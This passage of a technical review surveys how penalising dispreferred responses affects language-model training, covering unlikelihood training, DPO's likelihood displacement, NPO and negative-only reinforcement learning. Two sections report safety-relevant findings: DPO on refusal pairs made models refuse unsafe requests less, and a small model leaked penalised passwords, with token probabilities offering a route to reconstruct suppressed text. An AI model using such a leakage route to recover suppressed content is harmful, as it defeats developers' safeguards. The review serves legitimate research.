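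Applying the formula to the whole response doesn't solve the problem. The loss would be $-\log(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability of the response, and its gradient is $P/(1-P)$ times the gradient of $\log P$. If a response has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, $P$ is about $10^{-30}$ and the model learns practically nothing.

Training on a preferred response at the same time helps to protect the good tokens, but only partly. Suppose both responses in a pair start with the same words. For each shared token, SFT on the preferred response pushes the logit up by $1-p$, and the penalty on the dispreferred response pushes it down by $\alpha p$. The net push is

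$$1 - (1+\alpha)\,p$$

which is zero at $p = 1/(1+\alpha)$. If $\alpha = 1$, training pulls every shared token towards a probability of 50%, including words that should be almost certain. If $\alpha = 0.1$, the balance is at 91%, and a model that samples its words would still go wrong about once in eleven such tokens.

The translation experiment avoided this conflict because every word in a negative example was wrong for its tag. An experiment in *Detecting and Exorcising Statistical Demons from Language Models with Anti-Models* (Wick, Silverstein and colleagues, 2020) did not avoid it. The "anti-model" was a trigram model, which chooses each word based only on the previous two. Its text sounds right for a few words at a time but makes little sense overall. The researchers trained another model on real text while penalising the anti-model's text, hoping the new model would rely less on short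 word sequences and more on grammar.

To test this, they checked whether the model preferred the correct verb in sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the singular "cabinet" may mislead it. In the hardest sentences, with five misleading nouns, the penalty reduced the error rate of a large LSTM (an older type of neural network) from 12.9% to 7.0%. But in sentences without misleading nouns, errors rose from 0.7% to 1.2%.

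The easy sentences make up about 95% of the test, so the overall error rate rose from roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. The penalty also weakened useful patterns in the trigram text, such as singular verbs right after singular nouns. For GPT-2, the penalty made little difference.

### The baseline in the DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with baselines including one they called "unlikelihood", which raised the log-probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the dispreferred one. They used it in a simple experiment on positive film reviews but left it out of their comparisons on summaries and dialogue because its responses were mostly meaningless. For example, when asked to summarise a Reddit post about a relationship, the model wrote "girl" and then repeated "when" until it reached the length limit.

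The baseline is named after Welleck and colleagues' method for reducing repetition, but it uses a different loss. It minimised $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, which is the SFT loss with its sign reversed, whereas their loss uses $\log(1-p)$ for each token. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the failure to minimising the reversed loss without constraint. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against reversing the SFT loss than against unlikelihood training in its original form.

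Tuan and Wang (2024) tested the original form alongside DPO and a method called ExMATE in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*. The models they trained on HH-RLHF included the 2.8-billion-parameter one that Rafailov and colleagues had used for dialogue. In these tests, unlikelihood training behaved much like SFT on the preferred responses. DPO opened the widest gap between preferred and dispreferred responses, but it also made the preferred responses much less likely.

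Their other dataset is a harder test for unlikelihood training because the good and bad examples share almost every token. They contain the same reply and differ only slightly in the preceding conversation. Unlikelihood training widened the gap but gave a higher perplexity than SFT, as we would expect from the balance point above, while DPO learned nothing useful.

Tuan and Wang explain these results by comparing the gradients. Where the two responses use different tokens, DPO mainly moves probability from the bad token to the good one, while unlikelihood training also changes the probabilities of all other tokens. For shared tokens, their approximation suggests that DPO can lower the probability of both responses. If the responses start with the same tokens, however, the terms for those tokens cancel in the DPO loss, so any change in their probabilities must come indirectly from the tokens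 that follow.

ExMATE avoids some of these problems. Its penalty is $\beta g$, where $g$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the bad response. The push against a token with probability $p$ is proportional to $g(1-p)$, so it is weak when the model is almost certain of that token. For a token that appears in both responses, the push from the preferred response outweighs the penalty as long as $\beta g$ is below one.

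In Tuan and Wang's experiments, ExMATE had the lowest perplexity but widened the gap only slightly. It worked best as preparation for DPO. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's replies in 56% of comparisons with a model that had SFT before DPO, and preferred the other model's replies in 38%. Tuan and Wang did not have GPT-4 judge replies from the model with unlikelihood training, so they showed that it was similar to SFT only in its probabilities.

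### What a purely penalised model learns

Welleck, Li, Zan, Wick and their colleagues all trained on good text alongside the penalty, so their results don't show what a model learns from bad responses alone. The gradient of the penalty gives a good indication, though. Penalising "1968" makes "1969" more likely only to the extent that the model already gave it a high probability, and the same is true of "1970". The model learns what to avoid in a given context, but what it writes instead depends on the probabilities it assigned before the penalty.

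Unlikelihood training on these responses teaches almost the reverse of imitating them, because it penalises the useful language and layout that SFT would reinforce. If the penalised model then does worse on a benchmark, it may have lost the answer format, and the result is not evidence of whether imitating the responses would have helped or harmed it.

A penalised run cannot replace SFT on dispreferred responses as a control for SFT on preferred ones, because it removes the practice with prompts and format that a matched control has to provide. A penalised run also needs its own control, such as the same penalty on the preferred responses. Since the strength of the penalty depends on the probability the model assigns to each token, the two sets of responses should be similar in token probability as well as length.

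## Where the probability goes when a response is pushed down

Reversing the sign of the SFT loss is called gradient ascent, because training then raises the loss instead of lowering it. Unlike unlikelihood training, gradient ascent pushes hardest against text the model is already very unlikely to write. The probability taken from a dispreferred response often doesn't go to the preferred one, even when the same loss also pushes the preferred response up.

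### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) showed that gradient ascent moves most of the freed probability to whatever output was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect.

Suppose a model chooses between four answers with probabilities $p_i$, and we penalise answer $a$ with a step of size $\eta$. The logits change by

$$-\eta\,(1-p_a) \ \text{ for answer } a, \qquad +\eta\,p_i \ \text{ for every other answer } i$$

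The table shows two separate steps from the same original probabilities, both with $\eta = 1$. The first pushes down the least likely answer, and the second pushes down the most likely one.

| Answer | Before | After penalising D | After penalising A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

When we penalise D, its probability falls by less than 0.01, but A's rises by 0.10. Nearly all of A's gain comes from B and C, which we did not penalise. When we penalise A, all the other answers gain probability.

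A short calculation explains the difference. For a small step, the log-probability of an answer $i$ other than $a$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\Big(p_i + p_a - \sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

The sum of squares here is 0.54. When D is the penalised answer, only answers with a probability above 0.53 gain, so only A gains. Squeezing is therefore worst when the model is confident, which makes the sum large, and when the penalised answer is unlikely, which makes $p_a$ small. Ren and Sutherland report the same two trends. They also prove that, for logistic regression, the penalised answer always loses probability and the most likely of the other answers always gains it.

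Penalising a likely answer still favours the leading alternative. In the last column, B goes from 2.2 times as likely as C to 2.5 times as likely. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) proves that a stronger penalty spreads probability less evenly among the remaining answers, unless they were equally likely to begin with.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) argues that penalties become harmful only once a rejected response is extremely unlikely, because pushing it down further teaches the model little and still distorts the other probabilities. The method therefore weakens the gradient there. Unlikelihood training already does this, since its push against D would be about a hundredth as strong.

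### Tracking responses during SFT and DPO

To test whether real models behave this way, Ren and Sutherland trained six models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the two responses and of several other texts, including rephrased versions, answers to different questions and random strings of words.

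During SFT on the preferred responses, the log-probability of those responses rose throughout. The log-probability of the dispreferred responses rose slightly at first, as it had in Hong and colleagues' experiment with OPT-350M, but later fell. Ren and Sutherland explain this as a balance between two effects. Training on one response raises the probability of similar ones, but because probabilities must add up to one, it also lowers the probability of all other responses. The first effect weakens as the model fits its training data. The log-probability of random strings, which have little in common with the preferred responses, fell from the start.

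A preferred answer to a different training question also became steadily more likely. The researchers suggest that this could cause some hallucinations, because the model may answer one question with material it learned for another.

During DPO, every response Ren and Sutherland tracked became less likely, including the preferred one. The dispreferred response fell fastest, followed by its rephrasings. To find where the probability went, they added up the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred response. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes. SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred response more slowly, from −130 to −90.

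The model predicts each of these top tokens from the preceding words of the preferred response, not from the earlier top tokens, so together they do not form a text that the model would write. But the rise shows that the model became much more certain of whatever it already favoured. This may be why some models repeat themselves after long DPO training.

The remedy that Ren and Sutherland propose is to imitate both responses in each pair before starting DPO. The dispreferred response is then no longer unlikely when DPO begins to push against it, so the squeezing should be weaker. They compared this with the usual preparation, SFT on the preferred responses only:

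| Passes of DPO | Wins for imitating both, judged by ChatGPT (%) | Judged by Claude 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| 2 | 65.2 | 51.5 |
| 4 | 69.3 | 60.5 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 54.3 |

The size of the benefit differs between the two judges, but it is largest after four passes under both. The first row is a rare direct measurement of how much imitating dispreferred chat responses harms a model. Adding them to SFT made the model only slightly worse.

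### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred responses during preference training. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning.

They first produced it in a very simple setting, where a model had to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. After a round of SFT on the preferred words, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the probability of the preferred word before DPO and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

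| Model | Preferred / dispreferred | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | mainly forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", forms of "sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |

The last case is harmless, since lowercase "yes" means the same as "Yes". In the first two, training a model to choose between two words with similar meanings made it more likely to give the opposite answer.

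The squeezing effect as calculated above cannot explain this, because "No" was already the most likely word, and a penalty on "Never" should have made "No" even more likely. But that calculation assumes training can change each logit separately. In a real model, a logit is the dot product of a hidden embedding, which represents the text so far, and the candidate token's unembedding vector. Changing the hidden embedding moves all the logits together.

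A made-up example in two dimensions shows what can go wrong. Let the unembeddings be $(1, 0)$ for "Yes", $(-1, 0)$ for "No" and $(-1.5, 1)$ for "Never", which is a more emphatic negative. DPO moves the hidden embedding along the difference between the preferred and dispreferred words:

$$(-1, 0) - (-1.5, 1) = (0.5, -1)$$

One full step in this direction changes the logit of "Never" by −1.75, "No" by −0.5 and "Yes" by +0.5. This widens the gap between "No" and "Never" by 1.25, as DPO is meant to do, but "Yes" also rises relative to both. It rises because the two negative words mostly cancel in the subtraction, leaving a direction that points slightly towards agreement.

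### A refusal dataset that made models refuse less

Razin and colleagues then tested the effect on safety training. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two responses to each prompt from each model, and trained the model with DPO to prefer refusals. When both responses were refusals or neither was, a reward model chose the preferred one. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on new prompts were similar.

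In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. As with "No" and "Never", training on these pairs rewards one refusal and penalises another that is hardly different.

To predict which pairs cause displacement, the researchers derived a similarity score from their theory. They add up the hidden embeddings at every position of the preferred response to get a vector $S_w$, and do the same for the dispreferred response to get $S_l$. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

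$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \|S_w\|^2$$

A high score means that the model's hidden embeddings for the two responses are similar, but the score also depends on length. If every hidden embedding were the same vector $h$, and the preferred and dispreferred responses had $n_w$ and $n_l$ tokens, the score would equal $n_w(n_l - n_w)\|h\|^2$, which is positive whenever the dispreferred response is longer. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalised version to filter data.

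On UltraFeedback, the score was a good predictor of the fall in the preferred responses' log-probability. In separate DPO runs on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, the groups with higher scores always showed the larger fall. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred responses became more likely. Two simpler measures, the number of edits between the responses and the similarity of their last hidden embeddings, did not predict the fall.

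In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Using so few pairs could by itself explain a smaller drop, but not a rise. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more lowered the rates. Adding an SFT term for the preferred responses to the DPO loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less.

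In Geng and colleagues' heading experiment, pairs with the same number of headings left the model almost unchanged. Here, by contrast, DPO on only the pairs with two refusals lowered the refusal rate about as much as DPO on the full dataset did, and DPO on pairs of non-refusals lowered it too. Control pairs whose responses are equal in the trait under study can therefore still change that trait, so researchers should compare a model trained on them with the untrained model before treating the control as neutral.

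### Why the DPO loss allows this

Cho, Oh and colleagues point out in *Rethinking DPO* (2025) that the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's, so training can keep lowering the loss by pushing the rejected probability towards zero, almost regardless of the chosen one. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, halving the rejected probability to 0.05 raises the ratio as much as doubling the chosen one to 0.8, although it moves only 0.05 of probability instead of 0.4.

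Their remedy replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities. The mixture cannot reach zero, so suppressing the rejected response further eventually barely lowers the loss. With this change, Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.3 on IFEval, compared with 72.7 for ordinary DPO, though each figure comes from a single run.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to a loss that does not account for responses outside the dataset. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) attributes it to the KL penalty from which DPO derives. That penalty applies the function $t \log t$ to the factor $t$ by which a response's probability changes, and this function is lowest at $t = 1/e$, about 0.37. The paper proves that a penalty can resist displacement only if its function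 is lowest at $t = 1$ or above. Both explanations are compatible with Razin and colleagues' theory, since a loss may permit displacement while the similarity of the responses determines how much occurs.

It is also unclear whether filtering is the best solution. The method in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* keeps UltraFeedback's difficult pairs and orders training by difficulty. It beat two modified DPO losses designed to keep the preferred response's probability from falling, one of which adds an SFT term.

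### DPO rarely reverses a ranking

DPO can make the preferred response more probable relative to the dispreferred one and still leave the dispreferred one more probable overall. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often models give the preferred response the higher probability. Most of the well-known chat models they tested did so for fewer than 60% of pairs in common datasets. When they trained a model with DPO on HH-RLHF, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs it originally misranked by the time its loss on held-out data was lowest.

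Their explanation follows from the loss. Let $c$ be the amount by which the reference model's log-probability for the dispreferred response exceeds that for the preferred one. The trained model ranks the pair correctly only when

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 20$, the loss on that pair has to fall from 0.69 to 0.13. A gap of 20 arises easily, since ten extra tokens with a probability of 0.14 each are enough to make a longer preferred response that much less likely.

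A low ranking accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a model writes badly. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose together with the win rate, the share of comparisons the model's own answers won. Later, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Measurements on a fixed set of responses therefore don't reliably predict what a model will write once training has moved it far from the reference model.

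### Negative preference optimisation

Researchers who want a model to forget private or harmful text often have only bad examples, with no preferred response to pair them with. Gradient ascent on such examples can ruin the whole model. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), or NPO, offers a gentler loss, which its developers obtained by dropping the preferred response from DPO:

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma(-\beta\,\Delta_l)$$

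NPO's gradient is the gradient ascent update multiplied by $2\sigma(\beta\Delta_l)$, where $\Delta_l$ is the change in the dispreferred response's log-probability since the start of training. This factor is 1 at the start. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to 0.24 once the log-probability has dropped by 20, and to 0.01 after a drop of 50. NPO's loss cannot go below zero. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

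NPO weakens the push as a response's probability falls from its starting value, however low that value was. A response that was very unlikely from the start therefore gets the same initial push as it would under gradient ascent, so we should expect some squeezing early in training.

### Following the penalty through a whole training run

Squeezing describes a single update. Over thousands of updates, and alongside a push towards good responses, a penalty might have a different effect. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tested this with a method they call endpoint probing:

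1. Train a model to the end and have it answer a set of held-out prompts. These answers are the endpoints.
2. Go back to a checkpoint saved during training, and compute the gradient of the SFT loss on the endpoints.
3. Compute the gradient of the part of the training loss under study, such as the penalty on dispreferred responses.
4. Take the dot product of the two gradients. A positive value means that this part of the loss was moving the model towards its eventual answers, and a negative value means that it was moving the model away.

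Because gradients are additive, the method can separate the effect of the penalty on dispreferred responses from the effect of the push towards preferred ones. Ren and Sutherland tracked probabilities, which shows only the combined effect.

For NPO, the score was positive at every checkpoint. Although the loss contains no preferred answers, the penalty steadily moved the model towards particular responses, which Wang and colleagues call implicit targets. The consistent sign is better evidence of a stable target than a positive average, which is unsurprising because the endpoints are where the run finished.

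In DPO on UltraFeedback, the effect of the penalty on dispreferred responses depended on the prompts and the stage of training. On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, most of the model's movement came from the push towards preferred responses, and the penalty had no clear direction. On HH-RLHF prompts, the push at first moved the model towards its eventual answers while the penalty moved it away from them, but both effects reversed later in training.

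Moving away from the endpoints is not necessarily harmful. In one run, the researchers removed the penalty early in training, when it had a negative score. In a separate run, they removed the push towards preferred responses late in training, when that had a negative score. Both changes lowered the model's win rate. A version of DPO that gradually shifts weight from the preferred responses to the penalty did better than ordinary DPO.

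Wang and colleagues also studied PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that reward a model's better answers and penalise its worse ones. In both methods, the penalty consistently counteracted the effect of the rewarded answers. They think this keeps the model exploring, although the scores can't show whether it finds better answers as a result.

They conclude that the squeezing account is accurate for penalties used alone or for single updates, but that researchers have overextended it to whole runs of DPO and PPO. The criticism seems fair, because some of the evidence for squeezing in DPO comes from total probabilities, which reflect both parts of the loss.

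### Penalising responses the model would not write

A penalty's effect on a model's behaviour also depends on where the penalised text comes from. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, classify training methods by whether they sample new responses from the model during training and whether they push any responses down. SFT on a fixed dataset does neither, ordinary DPO does only the second, and PPO does both. In their experiments, each feature helped, and the combination worked best. Both mattered most when good responses were unlikely under the reference model. When good responses were already likely, SFT on a fixed dataset could be enough.

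*Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, using counselling. In motivational interviewing, a counsellor helps clients find their own reasons to change a habit. When a client argues against changing, the counsellor can fail by confronting the client or by giving up on the goal. The researchers trained three chat models with DPO, using one or the other failure as the dispreferred response.

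The first attempt at DPO used failures that another language model had written on request. Training appeared to succeed, since the model came to favour the better response, relative to the reference model, in about 80% of training pairs. But the replies it generated didn't change. They changed only after training on failures sampled from the model itself.

The effect also depended on which failure was penalised, for the same reason. Qwen3-8B was confrontational in 35% of its sampled replies and gave up on the goal in 8.5%. Training against giving up on the goal had no detectable effect. After training against confrontation, a judge found the model better than the original at respecting the client's wishes in 61% of comparisons, but better at keeping to the goal in only 40%. When a client said he drank five or six beers over an evening, the original model replied that this could still be binge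 drinking. The trained model agreed with him and dropped the concern. Some of the probability taken from confrontational replies had evidently gone to replies that gave up on the goal.

The failed training on scripted replies may be compatible with Ren and Sutherland's finding that squeezing is strongest when the penalised response is unlikely, because the researchers tested the counselling models only with greedy decoding. In the four-answer example, penalising D raises A from 0.70 to 0.80, but greedy decoding selects A either way. Similarly, squeezing could have made the counselling models' replies less varied without changing the ones that the judge saw. Testing sampled replies as well would show whether this happened.

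The failure may also depend on the setting. The researchers used $\beta = 0.5$, which keeps the model close to the reference, and found that lower values made the on-policy penalty much stronger. Off-policy pairs can also change a model. Geng and colleagues raised Tülu's average score by six points with pairs written entirely by two small Qwen models. Those pairs contrasted two ordinary attempts at a task, whereas the scripted counselling failures were replies that the models being trained already avoided.

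Penalizing on-policy responses can also do harm. In the refusal experiment, the model generated both responses in every pair and still became less safe.

### Purely negatively reinforced text

A model has to learn something about a text to avoid it. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, asked whether that knowledge can later appear in the model's output. For example, if developers penalise a model for revealing a password and it memorises the password to avoid writing it, it might write the password in another context.

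Roger used Pythia-160M, a very small model, and passwords of 16 tokens drawn from a set of 26. Training had three phases:

1. The model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular".
2. DPO then taught it to prefer random passwords to 2,560 specific ones after "regular". The model saw each of these penalised passwords 60 times and learned to give them extremely low probability.
3. SFT taught it to write 95% of the penalised passwords after a different word, "reverse". The DPO training continued alongside.

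The model was never trained to write the other 5% of the penalised passwords. After "reverse", it still gave their tokens an average probability of about 4.3%, which is 13% higher than the 3.8% expected by chance. The effect was consistent across eight seeds. New random passwords, used as a control, stayed slightly below chance, so the result is not just an effect of measuring at the most favourable moment in the third phase.

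The effect is small. Compounded over 16 tokens, it makes a whole password about seven times as likely as chance, but chance is roughly one in $4 \times 10^{22}$. It appeared only in some Pythia models, and only when fewer than a quarter of the penalised passwords were held out. To produce it, Roger had to use the two different prefixes and freeze half of the network during the second phase. The experiment shows that such leakage is possible under conditions designed to produce it, but does not show that it is common.

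It differs from an ordinary jailbreak, which usually brings out something the model could already write before its safety training, because here the penalised examples were the model's only source for the held-out passwords. Roger also points out a more direct risk. Anyone who can see the model's token probabilities could look for suspiciously unlikely tokens and use them to reconstruct the text the developers wanted to suppress.

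## Reinforcement learning that only penalises wrong answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model's correct answers more likely and its wrong answers less likely. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested these effects separately by training one model only with rewards for correct answers and another only with penalties for wrong ones. The second model improved about as much as models trained with both, even though it had no correct answers to imitate.

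### Two losses that differ by a constant

Zhu and colleagues give each correct answer a reward of +1 and each wrong answer −1. The RLVR loss is then the sum of two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSR}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NSR}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

Minimising the first, called positive sample reinforcement (PSR), raises the total probability of correct answers. Minimising the second, called negative sample reinforcement (NSR), lowers the total probability of wrong answers.

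PSR and NSR have the same goal. The probabilities of all answers to a problem add up to one, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NSR}} = 1 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{PSR}}$ and the two losses have identical gradients. If the model could sample every possible answer, both methods would make the same update. In practice it samples eight answers to each problem, and the two methods differ in how they treat the answers it didn't sample.

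Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, A and B, and two wrong ones, C and D. The table shows one update with a step size of 1, after the model has sampled either A or C.

| Solution | Before | After reinforcing A | After penalising C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| B (correct) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| C (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| D (wrong) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

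Suppose a model can give four answers to a question, where A and B are correct and C and D are wrong. Reinforcing A makes B less likely, even though B is also correct. Penalising C makes B slightly more likely, but it also makes D slightly more likely.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*. If $C$ is the sum of the weights on the sampled answers, positive for correct ones and negative for wrong ones, the logit of an unsampled answer with probability $\pi$ changes by $-\eta C\pi$. PSR therefore lowers the logits of unsampled answers, because $C$ is positive, while NSR raises them, because $C$ is negative. GRPO scales its weights to sum to zero, so it does not directly change these logits.

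PSR and NSR also use the same labels for which answers are correct. NSR's success shows that a model can improve without imitating its correct answers, but it doesn't show that the labels are unnecessary. Testing that requires training with random or false rewards, which the next section covers.

### What pass@k measures

Zhu and colleagues report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. To estimate it, they sample $n$ answers to each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and average

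$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

over the problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong.

Small and large values of $k$ can rank models in opposite orders, because pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@k for large $k$ measures how many it can solve at all. Suppose one model always solves the first of two test problems and never the second, and another solves each 30% of the time. The first model's pass@1 and pass@16 are both 50%. The second has a pass@1 of 30%, but its pass@16 is $1 - 0.7^{16}$, or 99.7%.

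Lucky guesses also raise pass@$k$ more when $k$ is large. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@256 of about 23%.

A high pass@k, which researchers often treat as a sign of varied output, is only indirect evidence of it. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that the metric depends only on the chance of a correct answer, however similar the correct answers are. In their tests on GSM8K, correct solutions from a model trained with GRPO were 15% less varied in wording than those from the comparison model, but neither model consistently had the higher pass@8 or pass@32.

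### Results on mathematics

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset. They compared PSR and NSR with PPO and GRPO, which use both correct and wrong answers. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in per cent.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@16 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
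|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 22.2 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 26.6 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 28.4 | 50.0 |
| PSR (correct answers only) | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 21.7 | 43.3 |
| NSR (wrong answers only) | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 29.3 | 53.3 |

Negative sample reinforcement (NSR), which only penalises wrong answers, raised pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points, nearly as much as PPO's 13.4. Positive sample reinforcement (PSR), which only rewards correct answers, raised it by 10.9 points but lowered pass@256 by 5.7. The PSR model became more reliable on many problems but no longer solved some others, even in 256 attempts.

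At large $k$, NSR mostly preserved the untrained model's pass@$k$ rather than improving it. Its pass@256 on MATH is the same as the untrained model's. The larger difference on AIME 2025 is only two problems out of 30, with 16 solved instead of 14.

Yu and colleagues also varied GRPO's weights on correct answers, making them ten times larger or ten times smaller. With the smaller weights, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a higher pass@k than with ordinary GRPO on all three tests, and it kept up with the untrained model at $k = 256$. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) finds that, under standard sampling budgets, most RLVR updates count as overtraining if the aim is to solve as many problems as possible given many attempts.

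Zhu and colleagues switched off Qwen3-4B's optional reasoning mode. After NSR, the model's pass@1 on MATH was 94.0%, about the same as after GRPO (93.9%). PSR did not improve the model. With the reasoning mode on, the model scored 94.5% before this training, so the penalties seem to have brought out an ability it already had.

### Why the alternatives survive

Zhu and colleagues explain the results by looking at single tokens. If a token in a wrong answer has probability $p$, NSR pushes the logits as follows:

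$$\text{sampled token: } -p\,(1-p), \qquad \text{any other token } v\text{: } +p\,\pi_v$$

These logit changes equal those from unlikelihood training multiplied by $1-p$, so the other tokens' logits again rise in proportion to their existing probabilities. PSR reverses both signs, so it lowers the logit of every alternative to a token in a correct answer.

The extra factor protects tokens that the model is almost sure of, which are the ones that unlikelihood training penalises most.

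However, the formula describes an average, in which the factor $p$ reflects how often the model samples the token. In the loss that Zhu and colleagues used, each sampled token starts with a push of $-(1-p)$, as in gradient ascent. A rare token therefore gets a strong push when it appears in a wrong answer, but it seldom appears. This rarity should also limit the squeezing effect, which is worst when the penalised text is unlikely.

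NSR also penalises the good steps in wrong answers. The model can still learn which steps are better, because a step that leads to a wrong answer 30% of the time is penalised less often than one that does so 80% of the time. NSR no longer penalises a mistake once the model stops making it.

Entropy measurements during training fit this account. On test problems, the entropy of the model's predictions stayed close to its original level under NSR and fell quickly under PSR. PPO and GRPO were in between.

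### Domain strength as a condition

If NSR moves probability to the alternatives that were already likely, it should work only where some of them are good. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mirage or Method?* on mathematics and logic puzzles, comparing NSR with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that learns from both right and wrong answers. The logic puzzles came from SynLogic, a synthetic collection, and KOR-Bench, which tests reasoning with unfamiliar rules.

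| Model and test | Before | DAPO | NSR | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 1.5 | 24.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KOR-Bench logic | 8.0 | 46.4 | 6.8 | 31.2 |

On SynLogic, where both models started near zero, NSR produced no improvement and PSR produced more than half of DAPO's improvement. Wu and colleagues conclude that penalties are enough only when the model is already strong in the domain, which they judge by its pass@k before training.

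Suppose a puzzle has 1,000 equally likely answers, one of them correct. Completely ruling out one wrong answer raises the chance of the correct one only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 999. Once the model has found the correct answer, reinforcing it raises its probability directly. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that RLVR is more likely to improve a model on problems where its wrong answers vary than on problems where it keeps making the same mistake.

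Wu and colleagues draw a sharper boundary between strong and weak domains than their results support. They class Llama as weak at mathematics, yet NSR raised its score by 4.4 points, slightly more than PSR did, and DAPO raised it by 6.1. They class Qwen as strong on KOR-Bench's counterfactual puzzles, but there NSR raised its score from 17.2 to only 36.8, while DAPO raised it to 79.6. NSR's success may depend on whether the model finds at least some correct answers rather than on whether it is good at the task.

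Qwen may also have seen the mathematics tests before. When given the first 80% of each MATH500 question, it could complete 40% of the questions word for word. Wu and colleagues doubt that this explains NSR's success, because Qwen showed no such sign of memorisation on the counterfactual puzzles.

### Longer training and other models

Zhu and colleagues note that NSR starts to harm the model after hundreds of updates. A combined method that also trains on correct answers, at a tenth of the weight, did not have this problem and matched PPO's pass@1 on MATH.

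The decline is more serious in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* by Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025). By polarity they mean whether a sampled answer is correct or wrong. They trained three models for 300 steps on each polarity alone and on both together:

- **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** improved with either polarity, but less than with both. NSR's pass@32 only matched DAPO's.
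- **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B**, which had already learned from the reasoning traces of a much larger model, got worse with either polarity alone and kept getting worse as training went on.
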